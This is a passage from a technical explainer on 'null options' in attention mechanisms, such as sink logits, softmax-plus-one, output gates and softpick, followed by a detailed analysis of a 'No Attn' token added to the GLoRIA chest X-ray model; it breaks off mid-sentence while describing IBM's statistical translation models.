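| 3, −2, −2 | 0.987, 0.007, 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Ordinary softmax gives identical weights in the first two rows, but their null masses clearly differ. Because the null option's score, s₀, stays fixed, adding a constant to all the real scores now changes the result.

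That meaning depends on the number of inputs. An image divided into 576 patches, each with a score of −2, has a Z of 78 and a null mass of only 0.01 under softmax-plus-one. The null mass would reach 0.71 if every score fell to about −7.3. If the same model processed an image with four times as many patches, all with that score, the null mass would drop to 0.38. Null masses are therefore hard to compare between images of different sizes, or between models with different patch grids.

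Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, met this problem at a much larger scale. They trained a small language model to read a collection of documents and identify the one that answers a question. With 10,000 documents from the MS MARCO search dataset, it was right 0.2% of the time. Adding a learned sink logit to each layer raised this to 2.5%, while a conventional search model of the same size reached 20.2%. As the collection grew, the irrelevant documents' contribution to the softmax denominator grew by orders of magnitude, but the sink logit stayed constant. For given scores, a sink logit also leaves the ratios between the real weights unchanged, so it cannot increase a relevant document's weight relative to the irrelevant ones. Multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of documents closed most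 of the gap with the search model.

### Why a zero-value sink acts as a gate

If the null value is zero, the null option has the same effect as a gate, a multiplier between 0 and 1 on the head's output. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, give a full derivation, and Gollapudi and colleagues derive the same form for their sink. The first step is to rewrite each real weight by multiplying and dividing by Z:

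$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{Z + e^{s_0}} = \frac{e^{s_j}}{Z} \cdot \frac{Z}{Z + e^{s_0}} = \tilde a_j\,(1 - m)$$

Here ã_j is the weight that ordinary softmax would give to input j, and the second factor is the share of attention that stays on the real inputs. Because v₀ is zero, only the real inputs contribute to the output:

$$o = \sum_j a_j v_j = (1 - m)\sum_j \tilde a_j v_j$$

The output is ordinary attention over the real inputs, multiplied by 1 − m. Dividing the top and bottom of that factor by Z turns it into a sigmoid, the S-shaped function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)):

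$$1 - m = \frac{Z}{Z + e^{s_0}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{s_0 - \ln Z}} = \sigma(\ln Z - s_0)$$

ln Z is the *log-sum-exp* of the real scores. It lies between the highest real score and that score plus ln n, where n is the number of inputs, so it roughly measures how good the best match is. The gate is half open when the log-sum-exp equals the sink score.

In the numerical example, three scores of −2 have a log-sum-exp of −0.90. The gate is σ(−0.90) = 0.29 under softmax-plus-one and σ(−1.90) = 0.13 with a sink logit of 1. For scores of 3, −2 and −2, the log-sum-exp is 3.01 and the corresponding gates are 0.95 and 0.88. Each gate value is one minus the null mass in the table.

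The gate changes the length of the head's output but not its direction. In a standard transformer, the output is added to the residual stream, so a shorter output changes the stream less. But models that match images with text often use cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors. If such a model compares the head's output directly with a text vector, the gate doesn't affect the similarity, and the null option can influence the match only if its value is non-zero.

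A learned null value adds m·v₀ to the gated output, where m is the attention weight on the null token. Later layers could use this term as a signal of how little the head attended to real tokens. A zero-value sink can have a similar effect by accident if the layer adds a learned constant c to every real value. Ordinary attention passes on c in full because its weights sum to one. With the sink, the head passes on only (1 − m)c, so attention to nothing shrinks the constant part of the output.

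The identity also makes a sink logit easy to add to fast attention programs such as Flash Attention, which compute the log-sum-exp, ln Z, but never store the full table of weights. Fu and colleagues run standard Flash Attention over the real inputs, then multiply the result by σ(ln Z − s₀). This produces the same output as a sink logit and gives the null mass for every query with little extra computation.

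### A sink token in the input sequence

Another approach puts a learned token at the start of every training text and passes it through the whole network. Each layer computes the token's key and value with the same matrices it uses for words, whereas a null token has its own key and value in each attention layer.

In a language model that attends only to earlier tokens, this difference is smaller than it seems. The first token can attend only to itself, so its vectors are the same for every text once training ends. It acts as a null token with a fixed key and value in every layer, though training can't set them as freely. In an image model, where every token can attend to every other, an extra token can collect information about the image as it passes through the layers. Register tokens in vision transformers work this way, so attending to one may not be the same as attending to nothing.

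Xiao and colleagues compared the sink token with softmax-plus-one by training three language models of 160 million parameters each. They then limited each model to a window of 1,024 tokens, made up of the most recent tokens and sometimes the opening ones, and measured perplexity:

| Model | No opening tokens | First token kept | First four tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 |
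| Softmax-plus-one | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.01 |
| Learned sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

In the third model, the first token is the sink token, and keeping it was enough. The softmax-plus-one model failed badly without its opening tokens, even though its zero-value option was always available. It had evidently learned to use real tokens as sinks. This is one small model, but it shows that a model with a null option won't necessarily use it for all its unneeded attention.

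### Output gates

An *output gate* applies the multiplier directly. In the version that Fu and colleagues describe, each head has a learned vector w, and the gate depends on x, the vector of the position that the head is updating:

$$g = \sigma(w \cdot x), \qquad o = g \sum_j \tilde a_j v_j$$

Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses a finer version, with a separate gate for each coordinate of a head's output.

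The formula resembles the gate identity, but a zero-value sink's multiplier depends on how well the query matches the available keys, while an output gate's depends only on the position being updated. Suppose a model processes a report and an X-ray separately, then connects them with cross-attention. An output gate could learn to close for "stable", which rarely refers to anything visible in a single image. But its value for "effusion" would be the same whether or not the X-ray showed an effusion, whereas a sink could take more weight when no region matched. The difference is smaller in self-attention, where x may already contain information about the other inputs from earlier layers.

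An output gate also leaves the attention map unchanged. Bae and colleagues point out that the softmax weights still sum to one, so the map can show strong attention to one input while the gate removes nearly all of that input's effect. If each head has a single gate, multiplying the weights by the gate's value g corrects the map, but no single multiplier can correct it when each coordinate has its own gate.

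Bae and colleagues propose Affine-Scaled Attention, which applies a learned scale α to the weights themselves and then adds the same small amount to each:

$$a_j = \alpha\,\tilde a_j + \frac{\bar\alpha - \alpha}{N}$$

The scale α depends on x, ᾱ is its running average during training, and N is the number of keys. In a language model, they found that the total weight on real tokens varied more from query to query than it did with a sink logit. But when a query can attend to all N inputs, the weights sum to ᾱ whatever the value of α. Lowering α then spreads the attention more evenly without reducing the total, so this design is not really a null option in cross-attention over a whole image.

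### Functions without a fixed total

A model can also use *sigmoid attention*, which drops softmax's shared denominator and gives each input a weight of σ(s_j). Three scores of −2 give weights of 0.12 each, for a total of 0.36. Scores of 3, −2 and −2 give a total of 1.19, above softmax's maximum of 1. A score of 0 still gives a weight of 0.5, so a head needs scores well below zero to attend to almost nothing, and even lower scores when there are hundreds of inputs.

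*ReLU attention* sets each weight to max(0, s_j), so a negative score gives a weight of exactly zero. If all the scores are negative, the head outputs zero. The weights usually need scaling to keep their total from growing with input length, as in Ran-Milo's construction.

Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, tried to combine exact zeros with the stable training of softmax. They started by subtracting 1 from each exponential, so that negative scores give negative numbers, and then set those to zero with ReLU. Dividing by the sum of the results makes the positive scores share a total of one. This version fell behind ordinary softmax in longer training runs. Zuhri and colleagues suspect that some heads got stuck at zero, since inputs with negative scores received no gradient. Their final function lets negative scores count in the denominator:

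$$a_i = \frac{\max(0,\; e^{s_i} - 1)}{\sum_j \lvert e^{s_j} - 1 \rvert}$$

With softpick, scores of 3, −2 and −2 give weights of 19.09/20.81 (about 0.92), 0 and 0. If all three scores are −2, all three weights are zero. Zuhri and colleagues found no attention sinks in the models they trained with softpick.

The change to the denominator only partly solves the gradient problem. The gradient is still zero whenever every score for a query is negative, because small changes to the scores then leave all the weights at zero. If the head has wrongly given an input zero weight for such a query, it has to learn to attend to that input from other queries. Softmax-plus-one never cuts off the gradient completely, though the gradient becomes very small when the scores are very low.

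The amount by which softpick's weights fall short of one reflects the balance of positive and negative scores, not how good the match is, so it isn't a reliable null mass. In the example with one high score, the shortfall is 0.08. Three scores of 0.01 give weights that sum to 1, and three scores of −0.01 give weights that sum to 0, although the matches are almost equally weak. Under softmax-plus-one, the null mass is about 0.25 in both cases.

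### Zero vectors that count as absent

A token meant to be empty, such as padding, has a zero key, which still adds 1 to the softmax denominator and shrinks every other weight. Softmax-plus-one relies on this same effect, but Gong (2026), in *From Attention Masks to Inert Zero-Vector Tokens*, treats it as a defect. The empty token also receives an output, because its query is zero, so all its scores are zero and ordinary attention gives it the average of all the values.

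Gong's replacement, *OAttention*, calculates a presence p for each token from the length of its vector h, and uses it in two places:

$$p_i = \frac{\lVert h_i \rVert^2}{\tau + \lVert h_i \rVert^2}, \qquad o_i = p_i\,\frac{\sum_j p_j\, e^{s_{ij}}\, v_j}{\varepsilon + \sum_j p_j\, e^{s_{ij}}}$$

A zero vector has a presence of 0, and a vector much longer than √τ has a presence close to 1. The presence p_j removes empty tokens from the sums, and p_i makes an empty token's own output zero. The tiny constant ε only prevents division by zero. (The formula leaves out ordinary masking, which works as before.)

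A null option has to handle irrelevant inputs, whereas OAttention handles absent ones. When all the tokens have a presence near 1, OAttention is almost identical to ordinary attention, so a query that matches nothing still distributes a total weight of 1 over the real inputs. A model could withhold attention by shrinking a token's whole vector towards zero, but that would suppress every head at that position. Gong doesn't claim that training would lead a model to do this.

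Without further training, Gong added OAttention to TabPFN v3, a pretrained model that makes predictions from tables of data. Across 18 combinations of dataset and random seed, the average prediction error rose by 0.088%. With τ set to 10⁻⁸, ordinary tokens have a presence of almost exactly 1, so the error should change little. The result shows that OAttention can be harmless in a trained model, but not that it gives the model a new ability to withhold attention.

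In a second experiment, Gong inserted zero vectors into a small two-block transformer. OAttention alone did not keep them at zero, because position encodings and biases elsewhere in the network turned them into ordinary vectors. They stayed at exactly zero when Gong also applied the presence factor to those components, and in a separate version of the network built without such encodings and biases.

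### What each form shows in a map

The main differences for someone reading attention maps are these:

| Option | Can a reader get the null mass? | What makes it vary between queries? | Can the null value carry information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned null token | Yes, it is the token's weight | The null score and the real scores | Yes |
| Softmax-plus-one, or a zero key and value | Yes, one minus the sum of the real weights | The real scores | No |
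| Learned sink logit | Yes, one minus the sum of the real weights | The real scores | No |
| Sink token in the sequence | Yes, it is the token's weight | The sink's score and the real scores | Yes |
| Output gate | No, only a separate gate value | The vector of the position being updated | It has no null value |
| Sigmoid or ReLU | No, the weights have no fixed total | The total weight varies with the real scores | It has no null value |
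| Softpick | Only a shortfall that is hard to interpret | The signs and sizes of the real scores | It has no null value |

Bae and colleagues describe the sink logit as independent of the input and regard this as a limitation. The logit is one fixed number per head, but the null mass still changes with every query because it also depends on the real scores. However, a fixed logit can't raise the threshold for one word and lower it for another, as a learned null key can.

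Even when the null mass is easy to obtain, it may not include all the attention that a head effectively discards. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that a learned sink logit took most of the unneeded attention in some heads of a language model, while in others the first token remained the main sink. The final model leaves the logit out because it didn't consistently improve perplexity and made the model more complicated. Fu and colleagues mention that in DeepSeek-V4, too, the first token still receives substantial attention despite a learned sink.

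Fu and colleagues therefore suggest adding up the weight on every input that acts as a sink. If S is the set of these inputs, including the null option, the effective gate is

$$g = 1 - \sum_{j \in S} a_j$$

They propose finding the members of S with the same value-norm check, which looks for a large attention weight and a short value vector. A low null mass on its own is weak evidence that a head found something relevant, because the head may be attending to a no-op sink among the real inputs.

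### Adding a null option to a trained model

Using softmax-plus-one in a model already trained with ordinary softmax is risky, because that training leaves the overall level of the scores arbitrary. Adding 1 to the denominator would reduce a head's output by 71% if its three scores were all −2, but by only 4% if they were all 2. Miller therefore said that models would need retraining.

Fine-tuning can be enough to add a sink logit to a pretrained model. Gollapudi and colleagues added one while adapting Qwen3-0.6B to document search. The logit can start at a negative value, so that the model behaves almost as before and gradually learns to use the sink. The starting value shouldn't be too low, because the null mass m changes with the logit at a rate of m(1 − m), which is close to zero when m is close to zero. An output gate with a bias term can start close to 1, which also leaves the model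 almost unchanged at first. Replacing softmax with sigmoid, ReLU or softpick changes the attention weights much more, and Zuhri and colleagues trained their softpick models from scratch.

If a trained model already has no-op sinks, its existing weights provide an approximate null mass without any training. The gate identity holds approximately when the first token's value is close to zero, with the weight on that token as m. Fu and colleagues tested how good the approximation is by setting the first token's value to exactly zero in two models and averaging the results over nine benchmarks:

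| Model | Unchanged | Zeroed in all heads | Zeroed only in strong sink heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70.4 | 64.1 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 66.9 | 65.9 | 67.1 |

A strong sink head here is one that gives the first token more than 75% of its attention on average. In those heads the change made almost no difference, so the first token's weight is a reasonable measure of null mass. Fu and colleagues also call the loss negligible when the first token's value is zeroed in all heads, but Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU then fell from 75% to 50%. This suggests that in some of the other heads the first token's value carries information the model needs.

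## A worked case: the "No Attn" token in a chest X-ray model

Most of the null options described so far came from attempts to make language models more efficient or stable. McInerney and colleagues added one to make attention maps easier to interpret. To test whether it did, they compared the maps with regions marked on chest X-rays, altered the text to see if the maps changed with it, and had a radiologist rate the results.

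### How GLoRIA matches words with regions

*GLoRIA* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2021) trained the original model on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports because labelling medical images by hand is expensive. An image network divides each X-ray into a 19 by 19 grid of 361 regions and computes a vector for each one. A language model trained on clinical text computes a vector for each word of the report. GLoRIA then maps both kinds of vector into a shared space, so that a dot product can measure how well a word matches a region.

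Let t_i be the vector of word i and v_j the vector of region j. A softmax over t_i · v_j/τ, where τ is a tunable constant, gives word i an attention weight a_ij for each of the M = 361 regions. The weighted sum of the region vectors is a summary of the image, c_i, that leans towards the regions matching the word:

$$c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{M} a_{ij} v_j$$

Huang and colleagues also normalise each region's scores before the softmax to make the regions comparable. Unlike a standard attention head, which has separate keys and values, GLoRIA scores v_j against the word and then adds the same vector into the sum.

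GLoRIA next measures the cosine similarity between each word and its summary of the image. It combines these similarities into one score for the whole image–text pair:

$$Z = \tau' \ln \sum_i e^{\cos(c_i,\, t_i)/\tau'}$$

The *local contrastive loss* trains the model to give matching pairs higher scores than mismatched ones. If Z_{n,k} is the score of image n with text k, the loss for image n in a batch of N pairs is

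$$L_n = -\ln \frac{e^{Z_{n,n}/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{Z_{n,k}/\tau}}$$

A second term compares one text with all the images in the same way. GLoRIA also has a *global* contrastive loss, which uses a single vector for the whole image and another for the whole text, with no attention between them.

This training does not check where the attention falls. Huang and colleagues report a batch size of 48 in their supplement, so the model has to pick the right text out of 48. If it can do that without attending to the correct lung, the loss does not push it to attend there.

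Huang and colleagues printed attention maps for words such as "pneumonia" and "edema" that highlighted the right parts of the image. They acknowledged that attention is not explanation, but argued that well-trained weights should pick out the region a word refers to. But every word they chose names a visible finding, and a map for one word can't show whether another word would have produced the same map.

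### Adding the token

Many sentences in a radiology report don't refer to any particular region. McInerney and colleagues noticed that when an attention map was wrong, it often highlighted the edges or corners of the X-ray. They suspect that the model attends to a part of the image that looks much the same in every X-ray. They did not measure how often this happens.

GLoRIA's formulas suggest why training would barely penalize attention to an image corner. A region with a near-zero vector always scores about 0, so it can take most of a word's attention only when the other regions score well below zero. This makes the no-op sinks of language models harder to form here. A high-scoring region's vector must point in roughly the same direction as the word's, and it pulls c_i that way too. But a corner that looks the same in every X-ray raises the word's similarity with every image by about the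 same amount. The contrastive loss uses a softmax, which cancels equal additions to all the scores, so attention to the corner adds very little to the loss when the model compares images for a given text.

The "No Attn" token is a deliberate version of such a corner. McInerney and colleagues add one learned vector, u, to the set of region vectors just before the attention step, so a word can match u instead of any region.

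They do not say whether u also enters the weighted sum. It probably does, because GLoRIA sums the same vectors that it scores, and their code is a fork (a modified copy) of the published *GLoRIA* code. Unless they changed that step, a word with null mass m_i gets this summary of the image:

$$c_i = m_i u + \sum_{j=1}^{M} a_{ij} v_j$$

The answer matters because GLoRIA compares c_i with the word by cosine similarity, which a null option with a zero value can't affect. The local loss depends on u only if u contributes to the sum, so u has to contribute for training to adjust which words attend to it. It is then a null token whose key and value are the same vector, so a word that attends to it still receives some content, which is the same for every image.

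For given scores, rescaling the heatmap hides the token's effect on a single word's map, but not on a sentence's map. A sentence's map averages the weights of its words, and words with a high null mass count for less in that average. Suppose an image has only two regions, and the sentence has two words:

| | Right lung | Left lung | Null token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "effusion", ordinary softmax | 0.90 | 0.10 | none |
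| "stable", ordinary softmax | 0.20 | 0.80 | none |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.45 | none |
| "effusion", with a null token | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| "stable", with a null token | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.55 |

The right lung's share of the attention on the image rises from 55% to 82%, although the scores for the two lungs do not change. This effect could sharpen the attention map for any sentence that mixes words with and without a visible counterpart.

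### The data and the models compared

McInerney and colleagues trained their model on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays with their reports. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of it. According to *Ran Score* (2026), the collection holds 377,110 images of 65,379 patients, all from one hospital in Boston.

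The marked regions came from a second dataset built on the same images. *Chest ImaGenome Dataset for Clinical Reasoning* (2021) describes boxes around anatomical locations, such as the right lung or a clavicle, on frontal X-rays. McInerney and colleagues tested their models on the dataset's 1,000 manually checked image–report pairs, where each sentence comes with the boxes for the locations it mentions. Because the boxes mark anatomy rather than disease, the marked region for a sentence about a small pool of fluid at the base of the right lung may include the entire lung.

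Huang and colleagues had trained the released version of GLoRIA on the CheXpert dataset. McInerney and colleagues did not have the CheXpert reports, so they retrained GLoRIA on MIMIC-CXR, first without changes and then with the "No Attn" token. The version retrained without changes, called the retrained model here, is the fair baseline for the "No Attn" model.

They also trained several alternatives. Two hide parts of the text during training, one by masking 30% of all words and the other by masking half of the clinical terms. A third uses only sentences that report an abnormality. A fourth learns from marked regions directly, with 30 examples for fine-tuning and another 30 for deciding when to stop. As a control, they trained a model on randomly mismatched sentences, which contain no useful signal. (They also tested UNITER, a different design, but it receives the anatomical boxes as input,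 so its localization scores are not comparable.)

### How the tests work

*Localization* is how well a map's highlighted area matches the marked region. McInerney and colleagues mainly measured it with AUROC, the probability that a random pixel inside the boxes has a higher weight than a random pixel outside them. They report it as a percentage, so 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

A high score doesn't prove that the map depends on the sentence. The lungs take up most of a chest X-ray, and hospitals take these images in a standard way, so the lungs are in nearly the same place each time. A map that always highlights them will overlap many of the boxes. McInerney and colleagues therefore changed the text or the boxes and measured how far the AUROC fell:

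| Test | What changes | Where it should matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Left–right swap | "Left" becomes "right" in the sentence, and vice versa | Sentences about one lung |
| Random sentence | A sentence from elsewhere in the dataset replaces the original | Sentences reporting an abnormality |
| Shuffled boxes | Sentences in the same report exchange their boxes | Reports whose sentences refer to different regions |
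| Random boxes | Boxes from elsewhere in the dataset replace the original ones | Sentences reporting an abnormality |

The boxes stay fixed when the sentence changes, so a map that follows the text should move away from them, and its AUROC should fall. If the AUROC stays about the same, the text has little influence on where the map highlights. Shuffling the boxes within a report tests the same thing because it is equivalent to shuffling the sentences. Random boxes come from a different image, so they show how much the AUROC falls when the target is wrong.

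The subsets in the last column exclude easy cases. A sentence such as "No effusion is present" usually has boxes over both lungs, so swapping left and right can't affect it, and almost any map scores fairly well. The One Lung subset contains sentences with boxes over only one lung. The subset of diverse reports contains the 10% of cases whose reports have the least overlap between different sentences' boxes.

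McInerney and colleagues tried a fifth test on artificial sentences, replacing the medical condition with another that can occur in the same place. They drew no conclusion from it because even the model trained on random sentences reacted strongly.

### The released model mostly ignored the text

The released GLoRIA scored 69.07 overall and 65.48 on the One Lung subset, well above chance. But swapping left and right, or replacing the sentence with one from another patient's report, made almost no difference. Only random boxes substantially lowered the score. The map evidently depended on the image and hardly at all on the sentence.

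Newer models and other explanation methods have related problems. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* tested 11 attribution methods, which trace a model's answer back to parts of an X-ray, on six open vision-language models. The methods often failed to identify the evidence the models had used.

### What the token did for localization

The "No Attn" model localized slightly better than the retrained model on every subset:

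| Model | All sentences | Abnormal | One Lung | Diverse reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released GLoRIA | 69.07 | 69.51 | 65.48 | 65.01 |
| Retrained | 55.84 | 55.11 | 53.45 | 55.14 |
| "No Attn" token | 57.00 | 57.32 | 56.47 | 56.76 |
| Word masking | 61.44 | 61.80 | 58.14 | 60.23 |
| Abnormal sentences only | 55.89 | 57.59 | 54.68 | 55.33 |
| 30 labelled examples | 63.90 | 65.28 | 61.61 | 62.16 |
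| Random sentences | 38.88 | 41.10 | 41.15 | 41.47 |

The overall gain of 1.16 points is small and could be due to chance, since McInerney and colleagues report one result per model and no variation across repeated training runs. Masking clinical terms lowered the score by about the same amount, to 54.67. The gain of 3.02 points on the One Lung subset, where a map has to highlight one lung and not the other, is more convincing.

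The improvement is also concentrated in the brightest part of the map. On the One Lung subset, the share of the top 5% of pixels that fell inside the boxes rose from 25.6% to 35.4%, while the share for the top 30% barely changed, from 27.9% to 28.3%. AUROC counts all pixels equally, so it understates an improvement in the area a reader notices first.

Large boxes may also make the effect look smaller than it is. McInerney and colleagues repeated the evaluation after deleting each whole-lung box wherever the same sentence also had a smaller box on that side. The "No Attn" model's lead over the retrained model grew to 2.54 points (57.10 against 54.56).

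Even so, other changes made much more difference than the token. The released GLoRIA performed far better than every model retrained without marked regions. One possible reason is that CheXpert contains more disease. Only 8.86% of its images have the label "No Findings", whereas 21.80% of the reports used for retraining contain no abnormal sentence. This can't be the whole explanation, because training only on abnormal sentences left the overall AUROC at 55.89. The training text also differed. Huang and colleagues used the full summary section of each report, and McInerney and colleagues used single sentences.

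Thirty labelled examples raised the AUROC by about eight points, seven times as much as the token did. If a radiologist can mark 60 images, half of them for validation, using those labels is a more effective way to improve localization than adding the token.

### Whether the maps followed the text

The token did better on text sensitivity. When McInerney and colleagues swapped left and right, the "No Attn" model's AUROC fell further than that of any other retrained GLoRIA model except the one with 30 labelled examples. With random sentences and shuffled boxes, the model trained only on abnormal sentences was also more sensitive than the "No Attn" model.

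Word masking produced a higher AUROC than the "No Attn" token on every subset, but its maps changed less with the text. A model can therefore improve its localization by learning where findings usually appear, without relying more on the sentence it receives.

The results also support the idea that sentences describing nothing visible in the image cause part of the problem. Training only on abnormal sentences removes many of them from the data, while the token lets the model handle them separately. Both changes made the maps more sensitive to the text than ordinary retraining did.

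One example uses the sentence "Blunting of the left costophrenic angle suggests small effusion." (The costophrenic angle is the corner where the diaphragm meets the ribs.) When McInerney and colleagues changed "left" to "right", the "No Attn" model and the one trained on abnormal sentences produced the most sensible maps. Other models kept highlighting the original side or picked out irrelevant areas. But McInerney and colleagues say in both the paper and their conference poster that they cherry-picked this example, so it illustrates the improvement but doesn't show how common it is.

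A separate measure shows no clear improvement. For each image, McInerney and colleagues compared the attention weights for the original text with those for a random text, using the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is zero when two sets of weights are identical and grows as they diverge. They also calculated the entropy of the weights, which is highest when attention is spread evenly. Over 361 regions, the maximum is ln 361, or 5.889. The exponential of the entropy gives the number of regions that would have the same entropy if they shared the attention equally:

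| Model | Entropy | Equivalent number of equal regions | Divergence under random text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released GLoRIA | 5.828 | 340 | 0.08 |
| Retrained | 5.857 | 350 | 0.04 |
| "No Attn" token | 5.849 | 347 | 0.04 |
| Abnormal sentences only | 5.803 | 331 | 0.11 |
| 30 labelled examples | 5.677 | 292 | 0.17 |
| Random sentences | 5.889 | 361 | 0.00 |

With the token, the average map is still almost flat, and replacing the text changes it no more than before, except possibly on the One Lung subset. The divergence there is 0.04 instead of 0.03, but both figures are rounded to two decimal places, so the real difference could be very small. When the changes to the map are small, as here, a divergence of 0.04 means a region's weight typically changes by 20% to 28%, depending on whether the calculation adds or averages the two directions. For example, a region's weight might go from 0.28%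 of the attention to 0.35%.

These figures are consistent with the left–right test, because divergence and AUROC measure different things. Divergence measures any change in the weights, whether or not the change makes sense. AUROC depends only on how the pixels rank by weight, so a small change that moves the peak to the other lung can affect it greatly. The token may have made the changes more appropriate without making them bigger. A heatmap stretched to the full range of colours would make a small change look dramatic, even though most of the attention had stayed where it was.

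The "No Attn" model's larger drop in the left–right test may partly reflect its higher starting score. The retrained model scored only 53.45 on the One Lung subset, so its maps barely favoured the correct lung to begin with, and its score had less room to fall when the sentence named the other side.

### The radiologist's ratings

The ratings are the strongest evidence for the token. A radiologist rated 50 cases for each model by answering three questions on a five-point scale. The first asked how much of the relevant region the heatmap covered (recall), and the second how much of the heatmap was relevant (precision). Each point on these two scales covered a range of 20 percentage points. The third asked how intuitive the heatmap was, from 1 for useless or misleading to 5 for almost exactly what the radiologist would have drawn.

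The released GLoRIA averaged 3.1 for recall, 1.8 for precision and 1.7 for intuitiveness, despite having the best AUROC of the GLoRIA models. The retrained model scored about the same on precision and intuitiveness, and lower on recall. The "No Attn" model scored highest on both precision and intuitiveness, above even the model with 30 labelled examples. McInerney and colleagues think the imprecise boxes may have lowered the 30-example model's scores, since it learned to highlight whole anatomical areas.

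The procedure guarded against some kinds of bias. The radiologist chose a sentence before seeing any heatmaps, then rated every model on it, with the models' names changed at random from case to case. If no sentence in the report was suitable, the radiologist could write one. The "No Attn" model also did better than the released GLoRIA on the radiologist's own sentences, but there were only six.

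However, the blinding may not have been complete. Only the "No Attn" model had null mass, which the interface showed in a corner of the image. This mark was often too faint to notice, but when visible it could have identified the model. Only one radiologist took part, so the study also can't show how far another would have agreed.

The instructions were to use sentences about a specific, clinically important abnormality wherever possible, so the ratings show that the token improved maps for sentences that have something to highlight. They are much weaker evidence of whether the model uses the token at the right times, which was also hard to judge because of how the interface displayed its use.

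### What the null mass measured

If the token works as intended, its null mass should be high when there is nothing to highlight. McInerney and colleagues found a correlation of −0.47 between the null mass and the presence of an abnormality, so the token tended to receive more attention when nothing was wrong. They suggest that software could hide the heatmap when the null mass is high.

A correlation of −0.47 accounts for about 22% of the variation, so it is too weak to rely on in any single case. It also doesn't show whether the null mass depends on the image or only on the wording. Reports on healthy lungs contain words such as "no" and "clear", and the token could learn to match those words whatever the X-ray looks like. In addition, a sentence can report nothing wrong and still refer to a definite region to highlight, as "The heart is normal in size" does.

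The null mass also correlated at −0.30 with the overlap between the boxes and the brightest 10% of the map. McInerney and colleagues take this as a sign that the null mass can identify maps the model is not confident in. Some of the correlation may come from the size of the boxes. Overlap here is the area that the bright region and the boxes share, divided by the total area they cover together. It can therefore reach at most 17% (10/60) when the boxes cover 60% of the image, but up to 50% when they cover 20%. Sentences that report nothing abnormal often have boxes over both lungs, so their overlap would be low even if their maps were no worse.

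The null mass was harder to interpret in the heatmaps. McInerney and colleagues used the same colour scale for the token's weight and the image's weights. When the token received much more attention than any single region, its corner was shown in the brightest colour and the rest of the map was too faint to see. The radiologist gave these saturated heatmaps the lowest score, so a model that had correctly attended to the token instead of the image was scored as if it had failed. This probably lowered the "No Attn" model's ratings, and it makes the correlations between null mass and ratings unreliable.

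The token can saturate the heatmap even when it takes little of the attention. Attention spread evenly over 361 regions gives each one 0.28%, so a null mass of 3% would make the token about 11 times as bright as a typical region. The entropy suggests that the null mass may often have been this low. If McInerney and colleagues included the token in the entropy calculation, an average of 5.849 is possible only with an average null mass of about 3% or less. In that case, the token would have had much less influence on the sentence averages than in the two-word example above. If they left the token out and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one, the entropy puts no limit on the null mass.

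### The cost in matching images with sentences

McInerney and colleagues measured accuracy on a simple version of the task that GLoRIA trains on. The model compares an X-ray with two sentences, one from its own report and a random one from another report, and is correct if the sentence from its own report gets the higher similarity. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. *Local* accuracy uses the similarity calculated with attention, and *global* accuracy uses the similarity between the vectors for the whole image and the whole text.

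| | Local, retrained | Local, "No Attn" | Global, retrained | Global, "No Attn" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sentences | 70.2% | 67.3% | 82.9% | 81.9% |
| Abnormal | 63.8% | 61.8% | 86.4% | 85.0% |
| One Lung | 62.8% | 70.9% | 86.7% | 83.9% |
| Diverse reports | 75.4% | 69.0% | 84.1% | 80.2% |

The token lowered local accuracy by 2.9 points overall but raised it by 8.1 points on the One Lung subset. One explanation is that the more a sentence attends to the token, the less its local score depends on the image. Sentences that describe nothing visible would then be harder to match with the right X-ray, even if the retrained model had been matching them through irrelevant details. Accuracy on sentences about one lung would fall less, and might rise if the model no longer had to attend to ordinary regions when nothing in the image was relevant. But this doesn't explain why local accuracy also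 fell on abnormal sentences, or why it fell by 6.4 points on diverse reports.

The global results are a reason for caution about all of these differences. The global similarity doesn't use the token, so the token can affect it only by changing how the shared image and text networks learn. Yet the global results still fell on every subset, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. Either the token has a substantial indirect effect, or two training runs can differ by a few points for unrelated reasons. Repeating each run with different random seeds would help distinguish these explanations.

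Higher matching accuracy also did not mean better maps. Word masking had the best local accuracy, at 78.9%, but its maps were less intuitive and less sensitive to the text than those of the "No Attn" model. The model with 30 labelled examples had a local accuracy of 67.2%, almost the same as the "No Attn" model, and its maps followed the text best. A model can often recognise the right sentence from features that have little to do with the region the sentence describes, so a small loss in matching accuracy may be acceptable if it comes with a better map.

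McInerney's *Research Statement* later called letting the model "not attend" a promising direction. But matching images with sentences is the pretraining task, and the study did not test the token on the medical tasks for which Huang and colleagues built GLoRIA, such as detecting disease. The token's effect on those tasks could depend on the method. The classifier that Huang and colleagues trained on labelled X-rays used only the global image vector, which the token can influence indirectly at most. They also classified X-rays without labelled training examples, by comparing each image with written descriptions of diseases. This method averaged the global and local similarities, so any change the token made to local matching would directly affect the diagnoses.

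## Opting out in translation, captioning and image generation

The X-ray study did not show whether its null token responded to the image or only to the wording of the report. Translation research answers that question more directly. Translation systems had a null option two decades before they had attention.

### The NULL word in statistical translation

In 1993, Brown and colleagues at IBM published a series of statistical models that learned from pairs of translated sentences which words correspond. The models are meant to align each French word with the English word that produced it, but some French words have no English source. When "She likes music" is translated as "Elle aime la musique", for example, no English word corresponds to "la". Brown and colleagues therefore added an imaginary NULL word to every English sentence for such words to align with.

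In the simplest version, Model 1, every English position is equally likely in advance. The probability that the French word f came from the English word e_i, out of n words, is then

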